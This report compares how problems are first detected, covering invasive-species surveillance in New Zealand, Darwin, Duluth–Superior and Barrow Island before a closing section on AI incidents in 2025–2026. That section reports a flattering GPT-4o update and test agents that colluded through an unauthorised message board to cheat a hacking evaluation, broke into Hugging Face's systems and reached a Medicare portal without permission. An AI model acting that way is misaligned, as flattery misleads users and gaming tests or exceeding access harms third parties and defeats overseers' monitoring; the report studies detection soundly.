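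In the model, a new species establishes about once every 15 years, usually near one of four ports: Auckland, Tauranga, Wellington or Christchurch. Each population occupies a circle that grows slowly for several years, then speeds up until its edge advances by 10 or 50 km a year. The agency scatters traps at random over the riskiest fifth of each port's urban area, where the researchers assumed that 80% of the arrivals would settle. With *d* traps per square kilometre, an infested area of *a* square kilometres, and a probability *y* that a trap inside the circle detects the population, the chance of detection in a year is

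1 − e^(−*day*).

When the traps find a population, managers attempt eradication only if it is worth the money. If eradication costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the population would otherwise cause *L* in future losses, they go ahead when *C* is less than *pL*. The chance of success falls as the circle grows. The researchers estimated it from 34 past campaigns against wood-boring insects, of which 13 had succeeded. They then searched for the trap density that gives the lowest sum of surveillance, eradication and damage costs over a 30-year programme, with future costs discounted by 5% a year:

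| Traps each year | Surveillance | Eradication | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.6m | $775m | $776m |
| 50 | $0.7m | $1.4m | $692m | $694m |
| 1,000 | $5.6m | $0.7m | $543m | $549m |
| 10,185 | $54m | $0.5m | $422m | $476m |

Total cost is lowest with 10,185 traps, which save about $300 million compared with no traps. *Designing cost-efficient surveillance for early detection and control of multiple biological invaders* (2014), the journal version, gives the same result. A government that could afford only a tenth of that number would still get about three quarters of the net benefit, because the first traps are the most valuable. The first 50 prevent over $100 of damage and eradication costs for each dollar spent on them. Going from 1,000 traps to 10,185 prevents about $2.50 per extra dollar, and the last few traps save barely more than they cost.

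So many traps can be worthwhile because the infested area grows quickly. Under the growth formula, a slower-spreading pest covers about 0.05 square kilometres after four years and 0.6 after five. The 1,000-trap plan puts 2.8 traps per square kilometre in Auckland, which gives about a 63% chance of detecting the five-year-old population in that year's trapping. The best plan puts 31 per square kilometre there, which gives about the same chance of detecting the four-year-old population. Eleven times as many traps therefore detect the pest about a year earlier, before the infested area grows elevenfold.

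Auckland receives the most traps, 6,811, because it receives the most trade. Tauranga has 2,149, but their density, 64 per square kilometre, is twice that of Auckland's. The expected damage from pests landing in Tauranga is about half of Auckland's, but the trapped area is less than a sixth as large, so each trap there protects against more damage.

### How far to trust the optimum

Epanchin-Niell and colleagues tested many alternative assumptions, and trapping was worth its cost under all of them. The best number of traps changed with the assumptions, most of all with the discount rate, because much of the damage comes decades after a pest arrives. The researchers describe many of their inputs as best guesses.

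Nguyen and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, used a similar model of the same ports but guessed that more of the new species would be highly damaging and that a general trap inside an infested area would detect the pest 15% of the time instead of 60%. The best number of general traps across the four regions was then about 113,000, eleven times the earlier figure, at a cost of about $574 million over 30 years. Tauranga would have one trap about every 38 m. Both models support trapping, but their optimal numbers differ too much for either to be a safe basis for a budget.

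The sensitivity assumed for a trap depends on the density of beetles. Work on the southern pine beetle suggests that a baited funnel trap effectively samples about 0.1 hectares. If an infested area holds *b* beetles per hectare, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1*b). A sensitivity of 60% corresponds to about nine beetles per hectare, and 15% to fewer than two. Nobody can know the density of a species that has not yet arrived, and it is probably lowest in the first years, when detection would be most valuable.

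The U.S. Department of Agriculture has a practical version of this approach. *Cost-efficient Surveillance Allocation Tool (CESAT) Overview* (Epanchin-Niell, 2019) describes a program that divides a survey budget among pests, sites and traps. Users must estimate each pest's chance of introduction, rate of spread, and damage and control costs. Such a tool can help decide which port should have more traps even if the total it recommends is unreliable, because an error that affects every port equally has less influence on the ranking.

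### When someone else would find the pest anyway

A trap is less useful if a gardener or forester would soon have found the pest anyway. Epanchin-Niell and colleagues assumed that without traps a population stays hidden for a fixed number of years and is then certain to be found. They did not report how the best number of traps changes with the length of that period, but a simpler model shows the relationship.

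Suppose that other people find a hidden population at a rate of *u* per year and that each trap adds *k* to the rate. With *n* traps, the average time to detection is 1/(*kn* + *u*) years. If each trap costs *c* a year, and a year's delay costs *B* on average after allowing for how rarely pests arrive, the total annual cost is

*cn* + *B*/(*kn* + *u*).

This is lowest when *kn* + *u* equals √(*Bk*/*c*), which gives

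*n* = (√(*Bk*/*c*) − *u*) / *k*.

The best overall rate of detection does not depend on who makes the finds, so traps only need to make up the difference between that rate and the rate at which the public finds the pest. In an invented example with *c* = $500, *k* = 0.001 and *B* = $2 million, the best overall rate is two detections per year, or an average wait of six months. If nobody else would ever find the pest, the agency needs 2,000 traps. If other people would find it after a year on average, it needs 1,000. If they would find it within six months on average, it needs none.

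The Brisbane estimate of a 2% monthly chance that the public finds fire ants in urban areas corresponds to *u* = 0.24. Public reports at that rate would reduce the best number of traps in this example by only 12%. They would probably replace even fewer traps for wood-boring beetles, which are harder to notice than stinging ants.

Fewer specialised traps are needed when delays in detection are less costly. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the chance of eradicating the species these traps target by 50%, the best mixed programme for Auckland needed 4,202 specialised traps instead of 15,061, and the other three regions no longer needed any.

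### Mussels in Darwin's marinas

There is no equivalent of a scent trap for most harbour species, so surveys have to search the surfaces, mud and open water directly. In 1998 and 1999, divers and biologists surveyed Darwin Harbour, in Australia's Northern Territory, once in the dry season and once after the rains, because the water and its species change between seasons. They identified 879 species across both surveys. The dry-season survey, in August 1998, found no introduced marine pests.

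On 27 March 1999 divers found a thin-shelled mussel covering pontoons, piles, ropes and ships' hulls in Cullen Bay Marina, at a density of 23,650 per square metre. Two days later a biologist identified it as the black-striped mussel (*Mytilopsis sallei*), which can clog ships' seawater pipes and smother harbour structures. By then a yacht with mussels on its hull had entered the lock on its way out of the marina.

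Authorities declared an environmental emergency and found the mussel in two other marinas. According to the Northern Territory Government's *Aquatic pest eradications*, the campaign cost the government more than A$2.2 million and was the first in the world to eradicate an established marine pest population. If the August survey would have found any mussels that were present, the species went undetected for at most about seven months.

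Eradication was easier in the marinas than it would have been in an open port. Darwin's tides rise and fall by about 8 m, so lock gates separate the marinas from the sea, and managers could close them. Wells (2019), in *Environmental Emergency*, notes that the mussel normally lives in fresh or brackish water. He suggests that larvae leaving the marina after the wet season died when they moved suddenly from fairly fresh water into much saltier water. If he is right, luck as well as a prompt survey helped the eradication succeed.

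The entry for the mussel *Mytilopsis sallei* in NIMPIS, Australia's national database of marine pests, lists later finds in Darwin on the hulls of foreign fishing boats in 2000, 2005 and 2006, and in the seawater systems of yachts in 2006, 2007 and 2010. None led to a known population. A diver inspecting a hull would miss mussels inside its pipes. Divers also cover only a small part of a harbour, struggle in cloudy water and can overlook young animals a few millimetres long. Their advantage is that they can find adults already living on a wall or a hull.

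### Settlement plates

After 1999 the Northern Territory set up a permanent surveillance programme. Staff hang arrays of plates and similar surfaces at wharves, marinas and a quarantine basin and inspect them after three and six months. Drifting larvae attach to the plates and grow there, as they would on a wharf pile. The programme has intercepted the black-striped mussel, the Asian green mussel and the charru mussel. The latest survey covered three wharves and a naval base in Darwin, according to the Northern Territory Department of Agriculture and Fisheries' *Marine pest survey 2025 report released* (2026).

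Plates reduce the need for diving and give biologists a clean sample of known age. They miss fish, crabs, burrowing worms and anything else that does not attach to a hard surface. They also depend on breeding, because they collect settling larvae. In an invented example, a harbour has 10,000 square metres of walls, piles and hulls, and the plates have a total area of 0.4 square metres. If larvae settle evenly, each larva has a 1 in 25,000 chance of landing on a plate, and about 75,000 must settle in the harbour to give a 95% chance that at least one lands on a plate. At the density in Cullen Bay, 75,000 mussels would cover about three square metres. Plates may therefore reveal a fast-breeding mussel while it still occupies a small area, but they would almost certainly miss the first few adults on a visiting hull.

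Larvae may prefer a bare plate to a crowded wall, which would make the plates more sensitive than this. They must also arrive while the plates are in the water and grow large enough to identify. A survey of Prince William Sound in Alaska in summer 2023 made small animals on its plastic panels easier to identify by using genetic tests as well as examining their form, according to PWSRCAC (2024), a citizens' council that monitors the oil industry there. DNA tests of many species at once, described in the section on DNA surveys, can also detect larvae in the water.

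### How much sampling Duluth–Superior needs

The harbour shared by Duluth and Superior, at the western end of Lake Superior, has been the main testing ground for freshwater surveys. Ships bring ballast water there from other ports. The harbour and lower St. Louis River cover more than 48 square kilometres. Trebitz, Kelly and colleagues (2009) wrote that the Great Lakes still had no comprehensive programme for the early detection of non-native species. Scientists from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency used the harbour to work out what such a programme would need.

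Surveyors sampled animal plankton, bottom-living invertebrates and fish, first at random sites spread evenly across the harbour, then in a few targeted areas. Hoffman, Kelly and colleagues report 21 non-native invertebrates and 10 non-native fish in *Effort and potential efficiencies for aquatic nonnative species early detection*. According to Kelly, Peterson and colleagues in *Early Detection of Invasive Species in Vulnerable Harbors and Embayments*, the work produced several first records of invaders, including the New Zealand mud snail and the quagga mussel.

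To know how much sampling is enough, the researchers have to estimate how many species they missed. They can do this from the rarest species in the catch. If many species turned up only once, others probably escaped by chance, whereas if nearly every species turned up repeatedly, the list is probably almost complete. With *S* species observed, *f*₁ of them seen once and *f*₂ seen twice, a common estimate of the total is

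*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If a survey finds 40 species, six of them once and three twice, the estimated total is 46, so the survey probably found about 87% of the species present. The estimate is a minimum, because very rare species may not appear in the catch at all.

Finding the last few species takes far more work than finding the rest. If each sample has a 10% chance of containing a species, 29 samples give a 95% chance of finding it. At 1%, it takes 299 samples, and at 0.1%, 2,995. The share of species found is useful for comparing survey designs, but a survey that finds 95% of all species may still have a poor chance of finding a new arrival, which is likely to be among the rarest species in the harbour.

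Targeted sampling can improve the odds of finding rare species. Trebitz and colleagues found a larger proportion of rare species with the same kind of effort when they returned to places where rare and non-native fish had turned up before. This works if the next invader favours the same places as earlier ones. Keeping some random sites helps detect invaders that settle elsewhere, and shows whether the targeted areas really are richer.

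### Which fish the nets miss

No single kind of gear samples a whole harbour. Hoffman, Schloesser and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Design for Early Detection of Aquatic Invasive Species in Great Lakes*, evaluated a pilot programme to detect new fishes in Duluth–Superior, Sault Ste. Marie and Thunder Bay. The programme included a routine review so that each year's results could improve the next survey. Slides by Schloesser show how the crews divided the work by depth. One layout had 20 fyke nets in water up to 1 m deep, 20 electrofishing stations between 1 and 2 m, and 10 trawls in deeper water. Another had 15 stations for each type of gear and used both fyke nets and electrofishing down to 1.8 m.

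To find the best mixture, the team drew 20 stations at random from the records for each of 66 combinations of the three gears and counted the species, repeating the draw ten times. This makes good use of existing data, but it favours the gear that catches the most species, which may not be the gear that would catch a particular invader. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *What We Do*, the most effective gear depends on a fish's size, habitat and behaviour. Fyke nets take fish that move along the shallows, trawls take those near the bottom in deeper water, and young fish can slip through the mesh of either. None of these gears is designed to catch mussels on a wall or snails in the mud. In *Status of Non-Indigenous Benthic Invertebrates in the Duluth-Superior Harbor*, Trebitz, West and colleagues (2010) concluded that surveys of bottom-living animals need several kinds of gear,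 a range of habitats and thorough identification.

Later work suggests that white bass had been in this harbour for up to five years before anyone detected them, even though it is heavily studied. For both white bass and gizzard shad, surveys that used DNA to identify the catch generally did as well as or better than surveys that caught older fish and identified them by eye.

The Daily Mining Gazette's *Scientists find proof of invasive shrimp in Lake Superior* (June 2026) reported that researchers had confirmed the bloody red shrimp in the lake. The shrimp was established in Lakes Huron and Erie by 2008, but that does not show how long it had been in Lake Superior. Michigan's natural resources department told the newspaper that it does not actively monitor for the shrimp because the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service already surveys all five Great Lakes with nets, other traditional gear and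 eDNA.

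## Barrow Island: surveillance designed to a stated probability of detection

On Barrow Island, off the north-west coast of Australia, the state government required a gas company's surveillance to detect new species with a stated probability, and planners calculated how many traps, surveys and observers that would take. At Duluth–Superior, by contrast, crews worked out how many species a given amount of sampling finds.

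### A gas plant on a nature reserve

Barrow Island covers 235 square kilometres and lies about 70 km from the mainland. It has been a nature reserve for over a century and still has mammals that have died out or become threatened elsewhere in Australia. An oilfield has operated there since 1964. Scott, McKirdy and colleagues count 32 invertebrate and 16 plant species introduced over the next 45 years or so (*Zero-tolerance biosecurity protects high-conservation-value island nature reserve*, 2017). Black rats and house mice had also reached the island, but earlier campaigns had eradicated both.

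Chevron and its partners chose the island for the Gorgon Project, a plant that liquefies gas from offshore fields. According to Robin Chapple, a Greens politician who opposed the project, the state's Environmental Protection Authority had found in 2006 that the risk of introducing species made it environmentally unacceptable. The Government of Western Australia approved a plant in 2007 and a larger one in August 2009, the second in its *Statement That a Proposal May Be Implemented* (2009). The company had to keep non-native species from establishing. It also had to run surveillance with a *power* of at least 0.8 to detect invaders early enough to eradicate them without serious environmental damage. Power here means the probability that the whole surveillance system would detect a population of a stated size.

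From September 2009 to September 2015, ships and aircraft brought 12.2 million tonnes of freight to the island, compared with an average of 2,300 tonnes a year during the oilfield period. Staff cleaned all cargo and inspected it twice before shipment, and inspectors checked it again on arrival. Surveillance on the island was meant to detect any invasive species that the inspections missed.

### From a required probability to a number of traps

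The government objected to every non-native species, so the planners could not draw up a list of targets. *Design of the quarantine surveillance for non-indigenous species of invertebrates* (Whittle, Jarrad and Mengersen, 2013) explains how they chose "exemplar" species instead: an ant, a snail, a paper wasp, a termite and a thrips (a tiny plant-feeding insect). The planners picked these for the methods needed to detect them, not for the danger they posed. For example, the pitfall traps that catch the ant would also catch many other ground-dwelling insects. The full programme, including vertebrates and plants, used 17 exemplars.

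For each exemplar, a group of biologists set a threshold population, large enough to detect but small enough to eradicate. The threshold was 100 individuals or separate groups for most of the invertebrates and ten for the black rat. It largely determines how much surveillance is needed. *Improved design method for biosecurity surveillance and early detection of non-indigenous rats* (Jarrad, Barrett and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,166 units of effort, such as a trap, a survey or a worker's three-week stint, for detecting a population of ten rats. Detecting a population of five would take 8,317 units, and a population of 100 only 434.

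The biologists also mapped where a species would probably arrive and survive. For invertebrates, they put 90% of the surveillance effort into entry points such as the airstrip, the landing sites and the workers' camp, and 10% into a buffer around them. They left the rest of the island to ordinary environmental monitoring, because covering it thinly would have added almost nothing.

For each method, they then estimated the area one unit covers, its chance of detecting the species there, and its cost and other drawbacks. The drawbacks included the shortage of specialists to identify specimens and the harm done by removing native animals. They used a spreadsheet to calculate from these estimates how many units of each method to use.

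### Combining the methods into one figure

In the rat plan, one baited camera covers 2,000 square metres, about 1.2% of the entry-point zone, and has an estimated 80% chance of recording a rat there. One camera therefore has a 0.96% chance of recording any particular rat. Seven cameras and ten rats give 70 such chances, so the probability of at least one record is

1 − (1 − 0.0096)^70 ≈ 0.49.

The plan gives these figures for some of its eleven methods:

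| Method at the entry points | Units | Chance of finding ten rats there |
|---|---|---|
| Planned survey by a biologist | 6 | 96% |
| Baited cameras | 7 | 49% |
| Chew cards, which record tooth marks | 6 | 30% |
| Untrained workers, three weeks each | 3,378 | 10% |
| Trained workers, three weeks each | 12 | 7% |
| Baited cage traps | 51 | 6% |

The cage traps score badly because native animals would fill them first.

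To combine methods, the planners multiplied the chances that each one misses. The termite plan is the simplest case because it has only two methods. Blocks of pine left on the ground at entry points have a 0.66 chance of detecting the termite, and inspections of natural wood in the buffer have a 0.42 chance. Together they give

1 − (1 − 0.66) × (1 − 0.42) = 1 − 0.34 × 0.58 ≈ 0.80,

which is exactly what the government required.

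However, the two methods cover different places. Inspecting wood in the buffer cannot find termites that live only at an entry point, so the chance of detecting those termites is 0.66. The combined figure is right only if a threshold population is present in both zones. The planners rounded up to whole units at every site, which raised the calculated power for termites to 0.87. By the same formula, the pine blocks alone would give about 0.71.

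Rounding up had a larger effect on the rat plan, and Jarrad and colleagues calculated its power as 0.9997. That figure also comes from multiplying the chances of missing the rats across zones. Taken separately, the chance of detecting ten rats is about 0.997 if they stay at the entry points, 0.84 if they are in the next zone out and 0.37 if they are in the zone beyond that. The biologists thought that 55% of the early risk lay in the first zone, 40% in the second and 5% in the third. Weighted by those shares, the average chance of detection is about 0.90, so the rat plan would still meet the condition, but the termite plan might not.

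### What inspectors, biologists and workers found

Over the six years, inspectors spent nearly 1.5 million hours on cargo. They and the people searching the island recorded organisms 7,136 times, but almost two thirds of these were false positives, because the organism was dead, could not have grown or was native to the island. Specialists could recognise the native ones because biologists had surveyed the island before construction began. *Biosecurity risks posed by a large sea-going passenger vessel* reports that over 3,430 kinds of land invertebrate are now known there, many still without a scientific name. In the first year of surveillance, searchers found 23 kinds of invertebrate that were not on the baseline list, and specialists judged all of them to be native.

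The records include 1,411 detections of non-native organisms at the border and 141 on the island beyond it, covering more than 200 non-native species. Of the 141 finds on the island, 59% (about 83) came from the contractor workforce, 29% from planned biological surveys and 12% from biologists' unstructured surveys. The surveillance took more than 140,000 person-hours a year, equivalent to about 80 full-time jobs. That is roughly 6,000 hours for each find on the island.

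Scott and colleagues report that no non-native species had established since the project began. Of the species described in the published accounts, the Asian house gecko probably came closest to establishing. *Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species* reports that it was first detected on the island in 2015, and that seven were found and eradicated. *Successful Application of Deep Learning to Biosecurity Surveillance* notes that the gecko has been linked to the displacement of at least six native gecko species on the mainland. Chapple counts 39 minor, two major and five critical breaches of quarantine, but does not say how he classified them.

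The absence of established species is better evidence that the border work was effective than that the surveillance was. The oilfield had gained roughly one introduced species a year, so at that rate about six would have arrived during the six years, even without the extra freight. The finding also depends on how well people searched, though for early arrivals it would hold even if the chance of detection had been considerably overestimated. If each year's surveillance had only a 30% chance of finding a species that arrived in the first year, the chance of missing it in all six years would be about 12%. Surveillance had only one chance to find a species that arrived in 2015.

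### Why the workforce found most

Workers spent their time where new species arrived. About half of the finds beyond the border came in with people, and the most common species included cockroaches and others that live alongside humans. Workers made about nine in ten of their finds inside buildings, where most traps and planned surveys could not be used. The biologists' planned surveys mainly covered natural habitat next to the work sites. Because the two groups mostly searched different places, the 59% does not mean that workers are better than biologists at spotting new insects.

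The rat plan counted 3,378 three-week stints by untrained staff, but a workforce of 2,500 would supply more than 43,000 a year. Counting them all would raise the workers' combined chance of finding ten rats at the entry points from 10% to about 73%, even though the planners assumed that each worker had only a 5% chance of noticing rats in a living space of 10 square metres. Whittle and colleagues deliberately reduced the workers' weight in the calculation, because observers who cost nothing extra would otherwise have displaced almost every other method. The number of finds later rose and fell with the number of people on the island, as one would expect from this reasoning.

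Training probably helped too. More than 53,000 people received biosecurity training before they travelled, and regular site briefings encouraged them to report anything suspicious, although reporting was voluntary. One company controlled the sites and ran the surveillance, so a report did not have to pass between a website, a ministry and a laboratory, as the report of the French whitefly did. Nobody compared trained workers with untrained ones, so the effect of the training is unknown.

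The workforce's share is close to the top of the range for independent finders in the United States, but those finders were mostly untrained and no employer was asking them to look. Like the national figures, it is a share of known finds, not a sensitivity. A cockroach in a kitchen is much easier to notice than a termite in a log, and the planners gave the workers no role in detecting termites.

### What the 0.8 assumes

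Most of the inputs are judgements. Where published measurements were missing, groups of biologists agreed on estimates in workshops. These included the threshold populations, which Jarrad and colleagues say nobody can verify by experiment. The calculation also assumes that each method's chance of missing an animal doesn't depend on whether the others miss it, and that animals spend their time evenly across a zone. Both assumptions may be wrong for newly arrived rats, which often avoid unfamiliar objects. A rat that avoids a cage trap may also avoid a baited ink pad, so several methods can miss the same rat.

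Jarrad and colleagues found that a modest number of extra units could make up for sensitivity estimates that were 10% too high. But a group of experts guessing how well a trap works on an island where it has never been used could easily be wrong by half. If every method were half as sensitive as assumed, a system with a calculated power of 0.80 would have a true power of about 0.55. The rat plan would still have a power of about 0.94 for rats at the entry points, because rounding up had given it a lot of spare capacity.

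The operators reported a power between 0.8 and 0.99. They obtained such figures by entering the number of traps and surveys completed into the design spreadsheet. This calculation confirms that staff did the planned work, but it cannot show that the traps are as sensitive as the biologists assumed.

A direct test would involve placing known targets on the island and counting how many the system found. None of the published accounts of the design or results describes such a test. Releasing live invaders would have defeated the purpose of the programme, but staff could have left dead insects in a storeroom or the camp to see whether workers reported them. Elsewhere, researchers have deliberately released rats on small islands, and Jarrad and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a mixture of methods finds rats more reliably than traps or bait alone.

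In the closest thing to a test of the system, Whittle and colleagues reasoned that if it worked as calculated, it should find about 80% of the native invertebrates already known to live on the island. In the first year it found only 10% to 61%, depending on the insect order or other group. They considered this inconclusive because a drought had made invertebrates scarce and the surveys were smaller than planned. The comparison is also imperfect because a native species may be rarer around the work sites than the threshold population. Still, it is the only published measurement for checking the 0.8 figure.

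### Who paid and who reported the results

Chevron ran the surveillance, and the Australian Government's research centres programme funded the design work with contributions from the company. Scott and colleagues report the effort in hours, not dollars. At an assumed A$60 an hour, the surveillance would cost about A$8 million a year and the six years of inspections about A$88 million, excluding equipment and the special containers and terminals. Whittle and colleagues say that cost hardly constrained them because the project was so valuable.

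Few of the people who judged the system were outsiders. Chevron staff helped write up both the rat plan and the six-year results. The rat plan describes its six vertebrate specialists as independent, but one of them worked for Chevron. The Quarantine Expert Panel, which oversees the system, also helped write up the results. Under Chevron Australia's *Quarantine Expert Panel Terms of Reference*, the panel advises both the company and the minister, and the Government of Western Australia's *Gorgon Gas Development Revised and Expanded Proposal* requires the company to provide the panel's resources. The counts may still be right, and the company had a strong reason to find invaders before they spread. But it also had a strong reason to report that none had established, so an independent survey of the island would be better evidence.

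In April 2023 the minister asked the Environmental Protection Authority to examine whether the quarantine condition, among others, was effective, according to the authority's *Section 46 inquiry into conditions*.

### From a closed island to an ordinary coast

On Barrow Island one operator controlled every ship, aircraft and building site, so it could write cleaning standards into contracts, ban plants and animals, and train everyone before they arrived. By contrast, Scott and colleagues cite an estimate that inspectors in the United States examine about 2% of international cargo. Greenslade, Burbidge and Lynch (2013), in *Keeping Australia's islands free of introduced rodents*, consider Barrow Island's level of biosecurity impossible to achieve even across all of Australia's islands.

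A port on an open coast has yachts, private gardens and lorries that carry containers inland within hours, so new species may arrive far from any trap. If surveillance has a 0.8 chance of finding a species that lands in the area it covers, the overall chance is 0.76 when 95% of arrivals land there and 0.24 when only 30% do, not counting finds elsewhere. A coastal agency would also struggle to tell a newcomer from an unrecorded native species without a survey like the one done on Barrow Island before construction.

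The calculation is easier to transfer to other places than the 0.8 probability of detection. Whittle and colleagues suggest using it to work out the power of existing programmes. An agency would have to state the size of population it hopes to find, the area each trap covers and the chance that a resident notices the pest, and then calculate how likely the whole programme is to detect a population of that size. Many of the inputs would still be guesses, but other people could see them and check the most important ones in the field.

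## How problems in AI systems were first noticed in 2025 and 2026

As with invasive species, it matters who first notices a problem in an AI system and how long that takes. AI developers carry out their own targeted surveillance by testing each model for known faults before release and using software to monitor for suspicious activity. They also hear about problems from customers and others who were not looking for them. The table lists five cases from 2025 and 2026. Two involved released products. In the other three, models that a company was still training or evaluating gained access to other organisations' computers without permission.

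| Case | System | Problem began | First to notice | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Released | 24 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI staff | About 3 days |
| Degraded Claude answers | Released | 5 August 2025 | Users | Days, then about 3 weeks until the company investigated |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Under test | 9 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Within a week |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | Under test | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 8 weeks |
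| Anthropic's test incidents | Under test | From April 2026 | Unclear | Up to 4 months until disclosure |

The start dates of these problems are more certain than those of most invasions, because AI companies can search their records of what their systems did. It is often harder to determine who first noticed a problem.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI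 rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the reversal to users' complaints.

Before the release, several of the expert testers who try out each new OpenAI model by hand had reported that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. The model did well on the formal tests, but none of them measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Managers went with the test scores over the testers' impressions, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

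One of those scores came from an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one, and analysts compare their reactions. The people who tried the update seemed to like it, but people often like being agreed with, so a more flattering model could easily score better. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training, so training and testing relied partly on the same kind of evidence and had the same weakness. A larger A/B test would probably have made the update look even safer.

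### A month of degraded answers from Claude

Users were also the first to notice a problem with Claude, the model family made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three faults in its servers lowered the quality of answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could exclude the most likely next word.

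Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The first fault initially misdirected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which helps explain the delay. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers caused many more requests to be misdirected, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

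Suppose that users complain about 5% of normal answers and 20% of degraded ones. When 0.8% of answers are degraded, the complaint rate rises from 5% to only 5.12%, and about 3% of complaints are about degraded answers. When 16% are degraded, the rate is 7.4%, and about 43% of complaints are about degraded answers. A company that investigated every small rise in complaints would mostly find random variation. It is also uncertain whether the earliest complaints detected the fault, since some may have come from people whose answers were no worse than usual.

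Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later messages tended to go there too, so some people had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Engineers checking a random sample would have needed about 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of including one of the 0.8% that went to the wrong server, and they would still have had to recognise that its answer was worse.

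Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints had no obvious common cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic.

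On 2 September, Anthropic undid the change that produced foreign characters, eight days after it began. On 4 September, it started correcting the misdirected requests, after 30 days, and undid the third change for Haiku 3.5, another Claude model. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, records on 12 September that users' reports suggested the same fault also affected a further model, Opus 3. Engineers had missed this even though they already understood the fault.

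### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was the first to notice an attack on its own systems. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running programs and using websites.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that the company had found earlier that week. Its software for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, had connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. Staff then used AI to examine a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. They did not know whose model was behind the attack.

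*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July, so Hugging Face detected it within a week of its start. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that staff could have reacted sooner.

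OpenAI recognised its part in the attack a week after it had ended. On 19 July a security alert led its staff to suspicious activity by agents, and on 20 July they connected this activity with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents came from a combination of its models, which it had been testing for hacking skills. The agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

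METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately but helped one another cheat through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also released publicly that month. The agents in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the public version, so the case belongs with those involving systems under test.

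### Signs that OpenAI had seen earlier

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this behaviour long before the alert on 19 July. These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for the June alert, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

- On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents on a shared internal service.
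- In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages, and agents using the internet when they had no permission to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents' message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.
- On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage of the service. The security team opened an incident the next day and later rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed.
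- By 8 July agents had set up a new message board.

At least three groups of OpenAI staff came across part of the problem before the attack began. One team saw it in late May, only about two weeks after the first note, but OpenAI took roughly eight more weeks to understand what the team had seen. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents had a message board or understand why their messages mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

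More sensitive monitoring would have done little to shorten this delay, since the June alert had worked. The people who received the separate signs needed to know what the others had seen, and to agree on what would justify stopping a test. Managers who found carp DNA above the Chicago barriers also had trouble deciding what a positive result meant, but their evidence was far weaker.

This account of the early signs comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood worked almost entirely from records of 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well it had investigated the incident. Greenblatt also notes that they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Companies have an incentive to play down signs they missed, so OpenAI's admission that staff saw some of them is probably reliable, but there may have been others.

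### The Medicare portal

OpenAI noticed the breach of an Australian government portal before the website's owner did. Early on 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent on a research task about medical spending gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which holds statistics on Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it reached patient records.

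In November a minister released emails and text messages about the breach. From these, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed how the news travelled:

- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI sent an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The address was one that takes security tips from the public.
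- On the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later, agency staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September they confirmed that the site had a vulnerability.
- Nine days after the email arrived, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it.

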